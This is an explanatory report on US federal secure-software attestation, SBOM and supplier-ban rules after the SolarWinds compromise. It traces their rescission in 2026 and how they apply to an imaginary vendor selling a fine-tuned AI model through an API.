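# Secure software attestation and supply-chain requirements for AI vendors

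## What does the US government ask its software suppliers to show?

US federal agencies rely largely on software from private companies. An agency can test a product before installing it but can seldom inspect the company that made it, so the government asks suppliers for signed statements about how they develop software, lists of the software's components, and confirmation that they avoid certain foreign equipment. These requirements were written mostly for ordinary software, but they also apply to companies that sell artificial intelligence. The government developed the first two after a hack of SolarWinds, a Texas software company, became public in December 2020.

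### The SolarWinds compromise

Many federal agencies ran Orion, a program SolarWinds sells for monitoring and managing computer networks. *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, dates the intrusion into SolarWinds to as early as January 2019 and attributes it to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. How the intruders first got in remains unclear. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* lists three likely routes: an unknown flaw in another company's product, password guessing, or tricking an employee.

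Programmers write source code, which is text that people can read and edit. Most programs also rely on ready-made components from elsewhere, called dependencies. In a sequence of steps called the build pipeline, an automated system gathers the source code and its dependencies, translates them into files that a computer can run, and packages the result for customers.

The attackers tampered with SolarWinds' software during the build and left the company's stored source code unchanged. They did a trial run in October 2019 with test code that Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate* describes as empty, serving only to show that an insertion would work. The real operation began in early 2020 with a tool that investigators named SUNSPOT. According to *SUNSPOT*, the security firm CrowdStrike's analysis of a build server, the tool checked every second whether a build was running. When it found Orion being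 built, it replaced one source file with a doctored version, then restored the original from a backup once the build finished. Before replacing the file, it checked that the file was the expected version, because a mismatch could have made the build fail and led developers to look for the cause.

SolarWinds then signed the result. A digital signature is a value that a company computes from a file with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the holder of the secret key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. The malicious code was already in the file when SolarWinds signed it, so the check succeeded without anyone having to steal the key.

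Customers followed good security practice by downloading the update from SolarWinds' own website and installing it. The hidden code was a backdoor that let the attackers send commands to the infected machine. It stayed dormant for up to two weeks, then disguised its traffic as Orion's normal communications, according to FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020). FireEye, a security company, found the operation after detecting intruders in its own systems.

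The often-cited figure of 18,000 victims is the number of customers who downloaded a tainted version. SolarWinds estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 of them. Some customers never installed the update, others ran it on servers without internet access, and the attackers ignored most of the rest. Nine federal agencies were among those hacked, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Chairwoman Maloney Issues Statement on GAO Audit of Federal Agency Response* (2022). The investigating agencies (the FBI, CISA, ODNI and NSA) judged in their *Joint Statement by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI)* (2021) that the purpose was to gather intelligence.

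### Why the buyers could not see it

A careful agency would have found that the signature was valid and the download came from the right place. If it had obtained Orion's source code and read every line, it would have been reading the clean version. Watching the program in a test laboratory for a week would probably have shown nothing either, because the backdoor was still dormant. FireEye found that the backdoor also looked for analysis and antivirus tools and held back when it detected certain ones.

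The tampering was visible only as a difference between the source code that went into the build and the program that came out. Only SolarWinds could compare the two, because its customers had only the finished product. As a remedy, the company began building its software in three separate environments, with different credentials for each, and comparing the results.

Agencies were not examining their supply chains very closely. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2021), testimony given a few months after the attack was discovered, cites a 2020 review of 23 agencies that found none had fully adopted the recognized practices for reducing supply-chain risk. Better practice would have helped with other risks and might have limited the damage once the attackers got in, but it would not have shown a buyer what happened on SolarWinds' build server.

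### Executive Order 14028

President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on May 12, 2021. Section 4 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2021), covers the software supply chain. It states that commercial software development often lacks transparency and "adequate controls to prevent tampering by malicious actors."

The order directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the government, to issue guidance under ten headings. Several seem to be responses to SolarWinds. Suppliers should keep their build environments administratively separate, require more than a password to log in, and monitor their systems for intrusions. They should keep records of provenance, meaning where each piece of code came from. They should also give purchasers a software bill of materials and attest that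 they follow secure development practices. For open-source software, which anyone may use and modify, they should attest to integrity and provenance "to the extent practicable", a qualification that matters a good deal for AI companies.

An executive order directs agencies, so this one affected suppliers through their sales to the government. It required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency management, to make agencies follow the guidance when buying software. It also started work on new contract terms for the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's general purchasing rules. The order distinguishes "civilian" agencies from the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and it left the most sensitive government systems, known as national security systems, to separate requirements.

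### Three kinds of assurance

In practice, a software attestation has meant a self-attestation, a supplier's signed statement about how it makes its software that no outsider has checked. The standard version is the *Secure Software Development Attestation Form*, released in March 2024 by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US civilian cybersecurity agency. The form traces its contents to NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), a list of recommended practices. Vought (2026), in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, made collecting the form optional for agencies.

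A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a product's components, the components within those, and how they all depend on each other. Executive Order 14028 compares it to the ingredients list on a food package. Its main use comes after delivery. When someone discovers a flaw in a popular component, an agency can search the SBOMs it has on file for that component instead of writing to every supplier and waiting for replies. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the agency wrote with partners in more than a dozen countries, says that SBOMs will not resolve every supply-chain concern. The Orion backdoor, for example, was inside a component that SolarWinds had made, so an accurate SBOM would have listed that component as a normal part of the product.

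Section 889 of the 2018 defense authorization act, which predates the discovery of the SolarWinds compromise by two years, restricts telecommunications and video surveillance equipment from five Chinese companies: Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. The purchasing rules that carry it out, titled *Prohibition on Contracting for Certain Telecommunications and Video Surveillance Services or Equipment*, contain two bans. Agencies may not buy systems that rely on the restricted equipment, and they may not contract with a company that uses such systems, even if the use has no connection with federal work. Other laws and orders exclude further products and suppliers by name.

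A company that answers one of these questions well may still answer the others badly. A company with an excellent build process can lose a contract because of the cameras in its car park. Another may never have owned a Huawei router but not know which open-source packages its product contains.

The rules arrived piecemeal:

- 2018: Congress passes Section 889. Its ban on purchases takes effect in August 2019, and its ban on contracting with users of the equipment a year later.
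- December 2020: FireEye discloses the SolarWinds compromise.
- May 2021: President Biden signs Executive Order 14028. The first official minimum contents for an SBOM follow in July.
- 2022 and 2023: OMB issues two memoranda, M-22-18 and M-23-16, which require agencies to collect attestations from software suppliers.
- March 2024: CISA releases the attestation form.
- July 2024: NIST supplements the SSDF with *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024).
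- January 2025: Executive Order 14144, which the Federal Register (2025) prints, adds measures on third-party software. Executive Order 14306 cuts some of them back in June.
- January 2026: OMB rescinds both memoranda.
- May 2026: CISA and its partners in the G7 group of large economies publish minimum contents for an SBOM for AI, which extends the list to models and datasets.
- June 2026: The council that writes the purchasing rules proposes to gather Section 889 and other security bans in one place, a change that a law-firm alert, *FAR Council Proposes Consolidated Part 40 Framework for Security and Supply Chain*, summarizes.
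- July 2026: CISA and its partners revise the general SBOM guidance.

### What an AI supplier has to protect

An AI model like those behind chatbots consists mainly of its weights, a huge collection of numbers. RAND, a research organization, uses the term for all the parameters that a model learns in training. During training, a program runs the model on enormous amounts of data and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. Ordinary software prepares the data, carries out the training, loads the finished model, and passes it a user's question.

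Training a model is roughly like building a conventional program, in that it takes in data and code and produces a file that customers use. A programmer can read a conventional program's source code and say what a given line does, but no person wrote the model's individual weights, and nobody can review them in that way.

Training a leading model from scratch is very expensive, so many companies start from someone else's. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A company can then fine-tune one for a particular job by training it further on a smaller set of new data. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, notes that customizing a model usually takes far less skill and computing power than training a new one. It also notes that hostile users can fine-tune a model to remove its safeguards.

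A break-in at an AI developer can lead to theft or tampering. Weights are files, so anyone who copies them has the model without having paid to train it. The weights of Meta's first Llama model leaked in March 2023, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Theft mainly harms the developer, and perhaps the developer's country if the thief is a rival government, while the customer's copy works as before. Tampering means altering a model or its software before the customer gets it, so the customer ends up running something other than what it paid for.

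The same intruder can both steal files and tamper with them. SolarWinds found that its attackers had corrupted the build and also moved files that it believes held source code for Orion and other products. Theft and tampering need different defenses, because keeping a file secret doesn't protect a customer who receives an altered copy, and even a perfect record of a file's integrity doesn't show whether someone has copied it. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights on purpose, but tampering is still a concern because an altered copy can circulate under the original's name.

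### An example vendor

A fairly small, imaginary American vendor can illustrate where each rule applies. It downloads an open-weight model that another organization trained and fine-tunes it on machines rented from a cloud provider, using common open-source packages. It sells the result to a civilian federal agency through an API, an interface that lets the agency's software send questions to the model and receive answers over the internet. The weights never leave the vendor's rented machines. The vendor also has an overseas office, where the landlord or a local manager once installed security cameras.

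Very little of this product is the vendor's own work. The vendor can describe how it ran the fine-tuning and who had access to the machines, but it did not see the original training and knows only what the developer chose to publish about the training data. An ordinary SBOM tool will find the open-source packages, but the model is the most important component and the one the vendor knows least about. The agency has even less access to the product than Orion's customers had, since they had the files.

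The cameras play no part in the AI service, but they could still matter under Section 889, because its ban on contracting covers equipment that a company uses outside its federal work. Whether the ban applies depends on who made the cameras and what they are for, and quite possibly nobody at headquarters knows those details.

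## What did companies promise by signing the attestation form?

NIST published the SSDF as advice. Two OMB memoranda then made part of it nearly a condition of sale, which a company could meet by signing the attestation form. OMB has since rescinded both memoranda.

### From advice to a condition of sale

Version 1.1 of the SSDF, which NIST released in February 2022, has four groups of practices. Prepare the Organization covers the people, tools and machines a company should have ready before it starts work. Protect the Software covers protecting code and finished releases from tampering and unauthorized access. Produce Well-Secured Software covers design, coding and testing. Respond to Vulnerabilities covers how the company handles flaws found in products that customers already use. Higgins and Bradley, in *Interim Procedures for the Collection of Secure Software Development Attestations*,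 a Commerce Department memorandum, give the framework's aims as fewer vulnerabilities in released software, less damage from those that remain, and fewer repeats of the same mistake.

On September 14, 2022, OMB issued the first memorandum, M-22-18, *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (Young, 2022). In it, OMB's director told agencies to use software only if its producer could attest to following practices from the SSDF. A company that declined to sign risked losing its federal customers.

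The council that writes the government's purchasing rules also planned to put the requirement into contracts. By spring 2024 it had not published a proposed rule, according to *What Does CISA's Secure Software Development Form Mean for Contractors?*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Agencies therefore had to ask for forms without a standard contract clause.

M-22-18 gave agencies 270 days to collect attestations for critical software and a year for the rest. Critical software is NIST's term for products with powerful roles, such as those that run with elevated privileges or control access to data. CISA was supposed to have a standard form ready within 120 days, but its first draft came out in April 2023, more than three months late. On June 9, 2023, two days before the first collection deadline, OMB issued M-23-16, *Update to Memorandum M-22-18* (Young, 2023), which moved the deadlines to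 three months after the form's approval for critical software and six months after for everything else. OMB approved the form on March 8, 2024, according to the law-firm alert *Software Developments* (Crowell, 2024), so the new deadlines fell on June 8 and September 8.

### The four clauses

The final text appears in *Secure Software Development Attestation* (2024), a copy of the form from the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of many agencies. The person signing attests "to the best of my knowledge" that the company "presently makes consistent use" of the listed practices. The promise is about how the company develops software, so a company could sign truthfully and still ship a program with serious flaws.

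The form has four numbered clauses, which don't line up with the SSDF's four groups. The first and longest concerns the environments, meaning the machines and accounts, in which the company writes and builds its software. The company promises to:

- separate these environments and protect each one;
- log, monitor and audit the trust relationships that determine who and what has access;
- require multi-factor authentication, which takes more than a password, and conditional access, which can depend on things like the device a person is using;
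- document and minimize the use of software that creates undue risk there;
- encrypt sensitive data such as passwords and keys;
- monitor operations continuously and respond to suspected and confirmed incidents.

Some of these promises are weaker than others. The company has to encrypt data only "to the extent practicable and based on risk", and take only "reasonable steps" to address risky software. The promise to separate environments has no such qualifier, but the form doesn't define how much separation is enough, so a company with two cloud accounts might make the same promise as one with physically isolated build machines. The clause also doesn't include a promise to build the software more than once and compare the results, which SolarWinds began doing after the attack.

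In the second clause, the company says that it makes "a good-faith effort to maintain trusted source code supply chains" by using automated tools or comparable processes that address the security of its own code and third-party components. One such tool is a scanner that checks a program's dependencies against lists of known flaws. Because the company promises only a good-faith effort, it has kept its word even if a tampered package gets through, as long as it was honestly using its tools.

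In the third clause, the company promises to maintain provenance for internal code and third-party components "to the greatest extent feasible". NIST defines provenance broadly, as a chronology of a component's origin, development, ownership, location and changes (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Releases Revised Draft of Secure Software Development Self-Attestation Form*, 2023). For an open-source package with hundreds of volunteer contributors, a full record may not exist. The wording is demanding, but the form doesn't say who decides what is feasible, so in practice the company decides first. Executive Order 14028 had attached a similar qualification to open-source software. The form extends it to code the company wrote itself, where keeping records should be much easier.

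In the fourth clause, the company promises to check for vulnerabilities with automated tools or comparable processes, both continuously and before each release. It also promises to have a policy for dealing with the flaws it finds before release, and to run a vulnerability disclosure program through which outsiders can report flaws. This clause is probably the firmest of the four, because an outsider can often tell from a company's website whether it has a disclosure program. But a policy to "address" flaws may still allow the company to ship a product with a known flaw it has decided to tolerate, and the company itself sets the only specific timelines for handling outsiders' reports.

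An appendix links the clauses to 31 separate tasks in the SSDF, but only "for reference purposes". For instance, it lists a task on reviewing a program's design for security beside the clause on vulnerability checks, which doesn't mention design review. Signers attested only to the clauses, so they committed to much less than the SSDF covers.

### Which software needed a form

The requirement covered software developed after September 14, 2022, and older software that went through a major version change after that date, such as a move from version 2.5 to 3.0. M-23-16 also covered older hosted services that the producer updates continuously, since these may never have a version 3.0. The example vendor's API service would have needed a form for this reason alone if the vendor continuously updated its code. Older software that received only minor updates was not covered.

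OMB defined software broadly enough to include firmware, operating systems, cloud services and products with software inside them. It also made four exemptions:

- **Software that agencies develop themselves.** A contractor's work could count as the agency's own if the agency could ensure secure practices from the first requirements through to maintenance. The agency's chief information officer decided doubtful cases.
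- **Open-source software that an agency obtains directly and free of charge.**
- **Other free, publicly available software, such as web browsers.** Young reasoned that users of such products have no chance to negotiate with the producer. Free trials of software that normally costs money still needed an attestation.
- **Third-party components inside a product.** Only the producer of the finished product had to attest, because OMB considered it best placed to secure the whole.

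An agency that downloaded an open-source library itself therefore did not need a signed attestation. If it bought a product containing the same library, the seller's promises about third-party components were in the second and third clauses. The extent of those promises is a little unclear, because a note in the final form limits the attestation to practices "for code developed by the producer", which is hard to reconcile with those two clauses.

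### Signing, and the alternatives

Either the company's chief executive or a designated employee with the authority to bind the company could sign. One form could cover a single product, several products or everything the company made. The form warns that a willfully false statement may be a crime.

The signature had no expiry date and applied to future versions of the product until the company told the agencies holding its form that its practices no longer conformed. The company promised to give this notice "if and when" it stopped using the practices consistently, but the form set no deadline for the notice and didn't say how serious a lapse had to be to require it.

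A company that couldn't attest to everything could instead list the practices it didn't follow, describe what it was doing to reduce the resulting risks, and submit a plan of action and milestones, which is a schedule for closing the gaps. Under M-22-18, the agency could then use the software if it found these documents satisfactory. M-23-16 also required the agency to ask OMB for an extension and send it the plan. If the agency didn't ask, it had to stop using the software.

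CISA seems to have expected many of these plans. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2023), a notice about the second draft, estimates that 16,688 producers would file a form and 14,105 would have to write a plan. If these forecasts were roughly right, most suppliers fell short of what the government called a minimum. The forecasts may not cover the whole government, because DHS, CISA's parent department, had described the estimates in the April 2023 notice as specific to itself.

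The company could instead submit a third-party assessment, and then nobody at the company had to sign. The assessor needed either a certification from FedRAMP, the government's security program for cloud services, or written approval from an agency official. Self-attestation was the default, but M-22-18 allowed agencies to require an assessment if a product was critical enough.

CISA's *Repository for Software Attestation and Artifacts Now Live* (2024) announced the opening of the agency's online repository on March 18, 2024. Companies could file there or email a PDF to the agency. Agencies can read and annotate the filings in the repository, but the public can't. The government's data catalog lists the collection as non-public under CISA's *Repository for Software Attestation and Artifacts (RSAA)*. A company could publish its own attestation, but OMB told agencies to keep plans of action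 off the web, and the form gives the same instruction about outside assessments.

### Objections to the form

The most basic objection came before CISA had drafted anything. At a meeting of a NIST advisory board in October 2022, Brett Baker, the inspector general of the National Archives, asked why OMB was relying on companies' word so soon after SolarWinds. "You can't just trust vendors," Baker said afterwards, according to Nextgov's *Agencies Shouldn't 'Just Trust' Software Vendors' Security Assurances, IG Warns* (2022). He wanted testing to make sure security controls worked. Mitch Herckis, who presented the policy for OMB, replied that senior people would have to sign and that he hoped companies would take this seriously. OMB also wanted to move quickly and avoid driving suppliers out of the federal market.

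The board's chair, Steve Lipner, who ran a software-security group founded by large technology companies, doubted that outside assessors would do much better. He expected them to produce mainly paperwork, and noted that SolarWinds had been through an outside security evaluation before the attack. Good assessors are also scarce. Lipner agreed with Baker that testing was valuable, and suggested auditing some of the companies that signed, chosen at random if necessary. That seems a sensible compromise, but the final form gives agencies no right to audit anyone.

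CISA received 110 comments on its first draft and released a second in November 2023. Suppliers' objections to the second draft were mostly about how much they would have to promise and who would have to sign. The first draft had let a chief executive delegate the signature, but the second required the chief executive or chief operating officer to sign personally. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, called this an undue burden on large companies with many products, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Coalition Submits Comments to CISA on Software Attestation Form*. In the final version, CISA let chief executives delegate again.

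The second draft also had companies promise to notify "all impacted agencies" if they stopped following the practices they had attested to. Suppliers objected that they often don't know which agencies use their products, since some sell through resellers and some agencies run shared services for others. CISA narrowed the duty to agencies that had received the company's form. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Finalizes Secure Software Development Self Attestation Form* credits this change partly to the Coalition's comments. The Coalition for Government Procurement's *Secure Software Self-Attestation Common Form* (2023), a letter from a separate group of federal contractors, had also asked for a deadline and a threshold for these notices, but CISA supplied neither.

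CISA's second draft, released in November, put no qualifier on the provenance requirement. The Cybersecurity Coalition asked CISA to require only a good-faith effort and to define provenance narrowly, as information about a library's attributes and about when and where the company got it. CISA added "to the greatest extent feasible" but left provenance undefined. It also added the exemption for third-party components and dropped a paragraph warning companies that agencies might also ask for an SBOM, though M-22-18 still allowed agencies to ask for one.

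CISA kept its estimate that each form would take 3 hours and 20 minutes, including the time to gather the information. The Cybersecurity Coalition estimated 200 to 1,000 hours per product. The Coalition for Government Procurement argued that a chief executive facing personal risk over a false statement would want several layers of internal review before signing. Suppliers had an interest in making the work sound heavy, but the time spent on the form affects how far a signature can be trusted. Three hours is about enough time to ask the head of engineering whether the company follows the listed practices, but checking the answer would take far longer.

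### What agencies did with the forms

From June 8, 2024, the Commerce Department required staff buying critical software to look for an existing attestation in CISA's repository or on the producer's website, and to request one if they found nothing. If the producer offered other documents instead, staff had to apply for an extension. If it offered nothing, they had to look for a different product. They could seek a waiver only if no alternative existed. The purchase then stayed on hold until OMB replied, and was canceled if OMB refused.

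There appears to be no public government-wide count of how many companies filed forms or how many products agencies gave up because a form was missing. M-23-16 committed OMB to start, by June 2024, collecting figures from agencies on plans of action, extensions and waivers.

The best official evidence concerns a single agency, the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC), which insures private pensions. Its inventory listed 75 pieces of critical software in December 2024, six months after the deadline. The PBGC Office of Inspector General's *PBGC's Software Self-Attestation Efforts Need Improvement* (2025) reports that 22 critical products still had attestations outstanding and that nine other attestations had arrived late. The auditors found 26 attestations on file but couldn't establish how many of the 75 entries had one, and the inventory didn't reliably record product or company names.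 PBGC officials were still using critical software without knowing whether its producer had promised anything, though other agencies may have done better.

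## What is required since the attestation mandate was rescinded?

Since January 23, 2026, federal agencies have decided for themselves whether to ask software suppliers for an attestation. A company may have to sign CISA's form for one agency and a reworded version for another, while a third may not require an attestation. A year earlier, the government had instead been moving toward checking whether signed attestations were true.

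### A plan to check the statements

President Biden issued Executive Order 14144, *Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2025), on January 16, 2025, four days before leaving office. The order acknowledges that, under the existing policy, some suppliers had committed to secure practices but still left well-known, exploitable flaws in their products.

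The order required OMB to recommend contract terms under which suppliers would send CISA their attestations in a machine-readable format, along with supporting "high-level artifacts." An artifact is a record showing that a company followed a practice, such as the log of a vulnerability scan. Suppliers would also have to list their civilian agency customers, which many had said they couldn't do.

CISA would then check that every form was complete and test a sample against the artifacts. The National Cyber Director, a White House official, would publish the results, naming the suppliers and software versions, and could refer failures to the Attorney General.

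This was similar to the random audits Steve Lipner suggested in 2022, but weaker, because CISA would have compared one set of a company's documents with another and the order gave it no right to inspect build systems. A company in SolarWinds' position, unaware of the intruder on its build server, could probably have passed.

CISA's checks were also to start only after purchasing rules changed. The order gave the council that writes those rules 120 days to review OMB's recommendations. The council was already behind, with three rule changes from Biden's 2021 order still pending in June 2025, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Rapid Reaction*.

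### What the June 2025 order removed

On June 6, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14306, *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2025). It deleted the whole passage on attestations, including the provisions on artifacts, CISA's checks and the publication of results. In an accompanying fact sheet, the White House criticized "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes", according to GovCIO Media's *Trump Overhauls Federal Cybersecurity with New Executive Order*. The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* (2025) describes a broader shift, in which earlier administrations had tried to centralize cybersecurity responsibilities at the federal level and this order handed some of them to industry or dropped them.

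Trump kept Biden's instruction to update the SSDF but deleted the next steps, in which OMB would have added selected new practices to M-22-18 and CISA would have revised the attestation form to match. His order also kept an instruction to issue recommendations on open-source software. CISA published a guide for agencies on that subject in July 2026, covering patching, risk assessments and participation in open-source projects (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Releases Open Source Software Security Guidance for Agencies*).

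The June order canceled the policy's next stage, new purchasing rules, but didn't rescind M-22-18 or M-23-16. Agencies still had to collect the form, and companies had to keep signing it, for more than seven months afterward. According to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026), many in industry took the cancellation as a sign that the administration disliked the form.

### What M-26-05 keeps

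Vought ended the mandate with memorandum M-26-05, which rescinds both earlier memoranda. It is only a few paragraphs long, and its force depends on its verbs:

- Agencies "shall" continue to keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware.
- They "shall" develop assurance policies and processes for both that match their own risks and missions.
- They "should" validate suppliers' security, using secure development principles and a comprehensive risk assessment.
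- They "may choose" to use the attestation form, and to adopt contract terms that require a current SBOM on request.

The memo also points agencies to the SSDF, to CISA's 2025 draft on the contents of an SBOM, and to a CISA framework for hardware bills of materials, which list the physical components of a device. CISA replaced the SBOM draft with a revised version in July 2026.

M-26-05 sets no deadline for the new policies, no minimum that each must contain and no duty to report to OMB. An agency could probably comply with a policy that requires very little of most suppliers. Agencies also no longer need an extension from OMB to use a product whose producer can't attest to everything, so the head of the agency decides whether to use it.

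The rescission also ended OMB's exemptions. An agency that downloads a free open-weight model can set its own security checks for it, although there is no seller to sign an attestation.

M-26-05 doesn't define "software", as lawyers at Covington point out on the firm's blog, Inside Government Contracts. M-22-18 had expressly included cloud services. M-26-05 makes agency heads responsible for what operates "on the agency's network", a phrase that fits poorly with a model running on machines the vendor rents. But a footnote about cloud platforms suggests that OMB had hosted products in mind.

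### SBOMs for software that runs elsewhere

According to that footnote, an agency that wants an SBOM for a cloud platform should specify one for the "runtime production environment", the live system that handles the agency's real data. Covington's lawyers read this as a warning to cloud providers that an SBOM drawn from a test environment won't be enough.

The distinction matters for AI sold through an API. When an agency installs a program, the SBOM describes the copy it has. An API vendor can replace a package, or the whole model, overnight while the agency's software keeps sending requests to the same address, so an SBOM from the day of the contract may soon be out of date.

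Asking for a current SBOM solves this only for the day of the request. An agency that wants to search its SBOMs whenever someone discovers a new flaw would have to keep requesting new ones or require automatic SBOM updates in the contract.

The example vendor would have to list the software on the machines the agency uses, not on any separate machines where it tests new versions of its model. That includes the software that loads the weights and answers questions, and the packages it depends on. This software runs on the cloud provider's systems, which the vendor may be unable to inspect. Vought's footnote doesn't specify how many of these layers the list should cover or whether it should include the model itself, so an agency that cares about either would need to put it in the contract.

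### Was the old process "unproven and burdensome"?

Vought's memo repeats the fact sheet's phrase and adds that the old process "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments."

Calling the form "unproven" seems fair, though the new approach is unproven too. There is no good public evidence that the form reduced flaws or break-ins. But agencies had been collecting forms under the final deadlines for less than 20 months, and the CISA checks that the White House canceled in June 2025 might have produced some evidence.

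The complaint about compliance also has some merit. NIST explains on its project page, *Secure Software Development Framework*, that it didn't intend the SSDF as a checklist and that companies should weigh risk, cost and feasibility when choosing practices. The attestation form used it much like a checklist. Tim Mackey of the security company Black Duck, who defends the policy, concedes that attestations are "prone to gamesmanship". In SC Media's *The Trump administration's recent OMB memo walks back important Secure-by-Design concepts*, he argues that they were the cheapest step up from trusting the supplier and that, together with the SSDF and SBOMs, they set a baseline for selling to the government.

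It is still hard to judge how burdensome the form was, because Vought gives no figures and the earlier estimates ranged from a few hours per form to 1,000 hours per product.

Vought's claim that the policy "diverted" agencies from developing tailored requirements is weaker. M-22-18 already allowed agencies to demand an SBOM or, for critical products, an outside assessment. Some agencies required their own modified versions of CISA's form, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026). Collecting forms may have taken up staff time that agencies could have spent developing tailored requirements, but the old policy didn't forbid them from doing so.

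Vought is right that the old memoranda neglected hardware, since they covered the software inside devices but not the physical parts. OMB could have fixed this by adding hardware requirements and leaving the software ones alone. M-26-05 directs agencies to have a hardware policy, but it doesn't require hardware suppliers to provide anything.

### What suppliers may face instead

Most of the published criticism comes from law firms that advise contractors. Morrison Foerster (2026) calls the new approach ad hoc and expects more uncertainty for companies selling to the government. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* warns that suppliers will have to follow each agency's requirements separately. The problem they describe is real, although these firms earn money by helping clients with complicated rules. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that a company that can truthfully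 sign CISA's form may not be able to sign an agency's version.

Small changes in wording could matter a lot to the example vendor. If an agency deleted "to the greatest extent feasible" from the provenance clause, the vendor would be promising a full history of a model that someone else trained, which it couldn't honestly do. A fairly small company also may not have anyone to read each agency's form closely enough to notice the deletion.

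Some suppliers will have less to do. The law firm Wiley notes in its alert *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026) that agencies may put less effort into collecting security information about some software, depending on the product and the mission. This worries Mackey, who thinks optional wording encourages companies to do just enough to make the sale. Mackey suggests that agencies use CISA's *Software Acquisition Guide*, which gives suppliers credit for work they have already done. For example, a supplier whose cloud product has FedRAMP authorization wouldn't have to prove the product's secure deployment again.

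### What agencies have done since

Agencies made differing demands of vendors before the mandate was rescinded, and there is little evidence of how much worse this problem has become. In late January, Wiley expected agencies to keep using CISA's form or contract-specific requests until they wrote broader guidance. Davis Wright Tremaine expected more variants of the form. Both forecasts date from the first weeks after the memo, and the modified forms that Davis Wright Tremaine had already seen date from when the mandate was still in force.

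Agencies may not be ready to design their own checks. A June 2026 GAO report found that several still lagged in managing supply-chain risks when buying critical technologies, according to a summary by the contracting consultancy iQuasar in *Week 5 June 2026* (2026). The 2020 review of 23 agencies found much the same, so the problem predates M-26-05.

The Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation had trouble keeping track of its attestations, partly because its software inventory was unreliable. This is also discouraging because, under M-26-05, agencies still keep an inventory and are expected to base an assurance policy on it.

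Nobody seems to have measured whether suppliers have relaxed their practices since January. Some of the effort to persuade them to build safer products has moved outside the government. Lauren Zabierek and Bob Lord, who led CISA's Secure by Design program, had helped persuade hundreds of companies to pledge to do so. In November 2026 they started their own organization to extend that work, according to *CISA's former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Such a pledge can influence a company that cares about its reputation, but it isn't a condition of sale.

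### Rules still in draft

The attestation requirement could still return through federal purchasing rules. The Federal Register's *Semiannual Regulatory Agenda* (September 2025) lists a planned rule, FAR Case 2023-002, that would limit agencies to software developed with secure practices and require producers to attest on a common form. The council planned to propose it in June 2026, though the agenda's dates are estimates. OMB has since rescinded the two memoranda cited in the plan, but the plan is also based on Executive Order 14028, and Trump's June 2025 order kept that order's instructions on attestation.

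The case was still open in late January 2026. That June, the council proposed its consolidated security rule, Part 40. Wiley's summary, *FAR Council Proposes Consolidated Part 40 Framework*, lists the Section 889 restrictions and bans on particular companies and foreign drones, but does not mention software attestation. The council could still propose a separate attestation rule, but that would not fit well with a policy of leaving the choice to agencies.

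The SSDF update has also run late. Trump's order called for a preliminary version by December 1, 2025, and a final one within 120 days of it. NIST released the draft, *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025), on December 17 and took comments until January 30. Its presentation on the update lists March 31, 2026, as the target for the final text. NIST's project page, last updated on April 13, still listed version 1.1 as the final version.

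The draft adds two practices. The first is to plan and carry out continuous improvements to the company's security processes. The second is to test updates and deliver them responsibly, preferably letting customers control when they take effect. To do this, the example vendor could let the agency stay on one version of the model until the agency has tested the next.

Finishing version 1.2 wouldn't by itself change what companies attest to in CISA's form, because Trump's order removed the step that would have added the new practices to it.

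### Mandatory, optional or proposed

| Item | Status | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of software and hardware | Mandatory | Agencies |
| Software and hardware assurance policies | Mandatory | Agencies |
| Section 889 bans | Mandatory | Agencies and suppliers |
| Attestation form | Optional | Suppliers, if the agency asks |
| SBOM on request | Optional | Suppliers, if the contract requires it |
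| SBOM of the running environment | Optional | Cloud suppliers, if the contract requires it |
| Hardware bill of materials | Optional | Suppliers, if the agency asks |
| SSDF version 1.1 | Optional | Agencies and suppliers |
| SSDF version 1.2 | Public draft, December 2025 | Agencies and suppliers |
| Attestation in the purchasing rules (FAR Case 2023-002) | Planned; case open in January 2026 | Agencies and suppliers |
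| Consolidated security rule (Part 40) | Proposed, June 2026 | Agencies and suppliers |

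## Do secure development rules cover model weights and training?

An agency can still ask an AI company to sign the attestation form, but CISA wrote the form for ordinary software. CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024) doesn't mention models, weights or training data. For the example vendor, the form clearly covers the code its engineers write and probably covers the machines they use for fine-tuning. Whether it covers the weights depends on a few undefined words. NIST's July 2024 supplement to the SSDF addresses weights and training data directly, but it is voluntary and came out four months after the form.

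### Which AI products needed a form

While M-22-18 was in force, the example vendor's service needed an attestation. The memo covered third-party software on an agency's own systems and software "otherwise affecting the agency's information." The model runs on machines the vendor rents, but agency staff send it questions and rely on its answers, so the service fits the second description.

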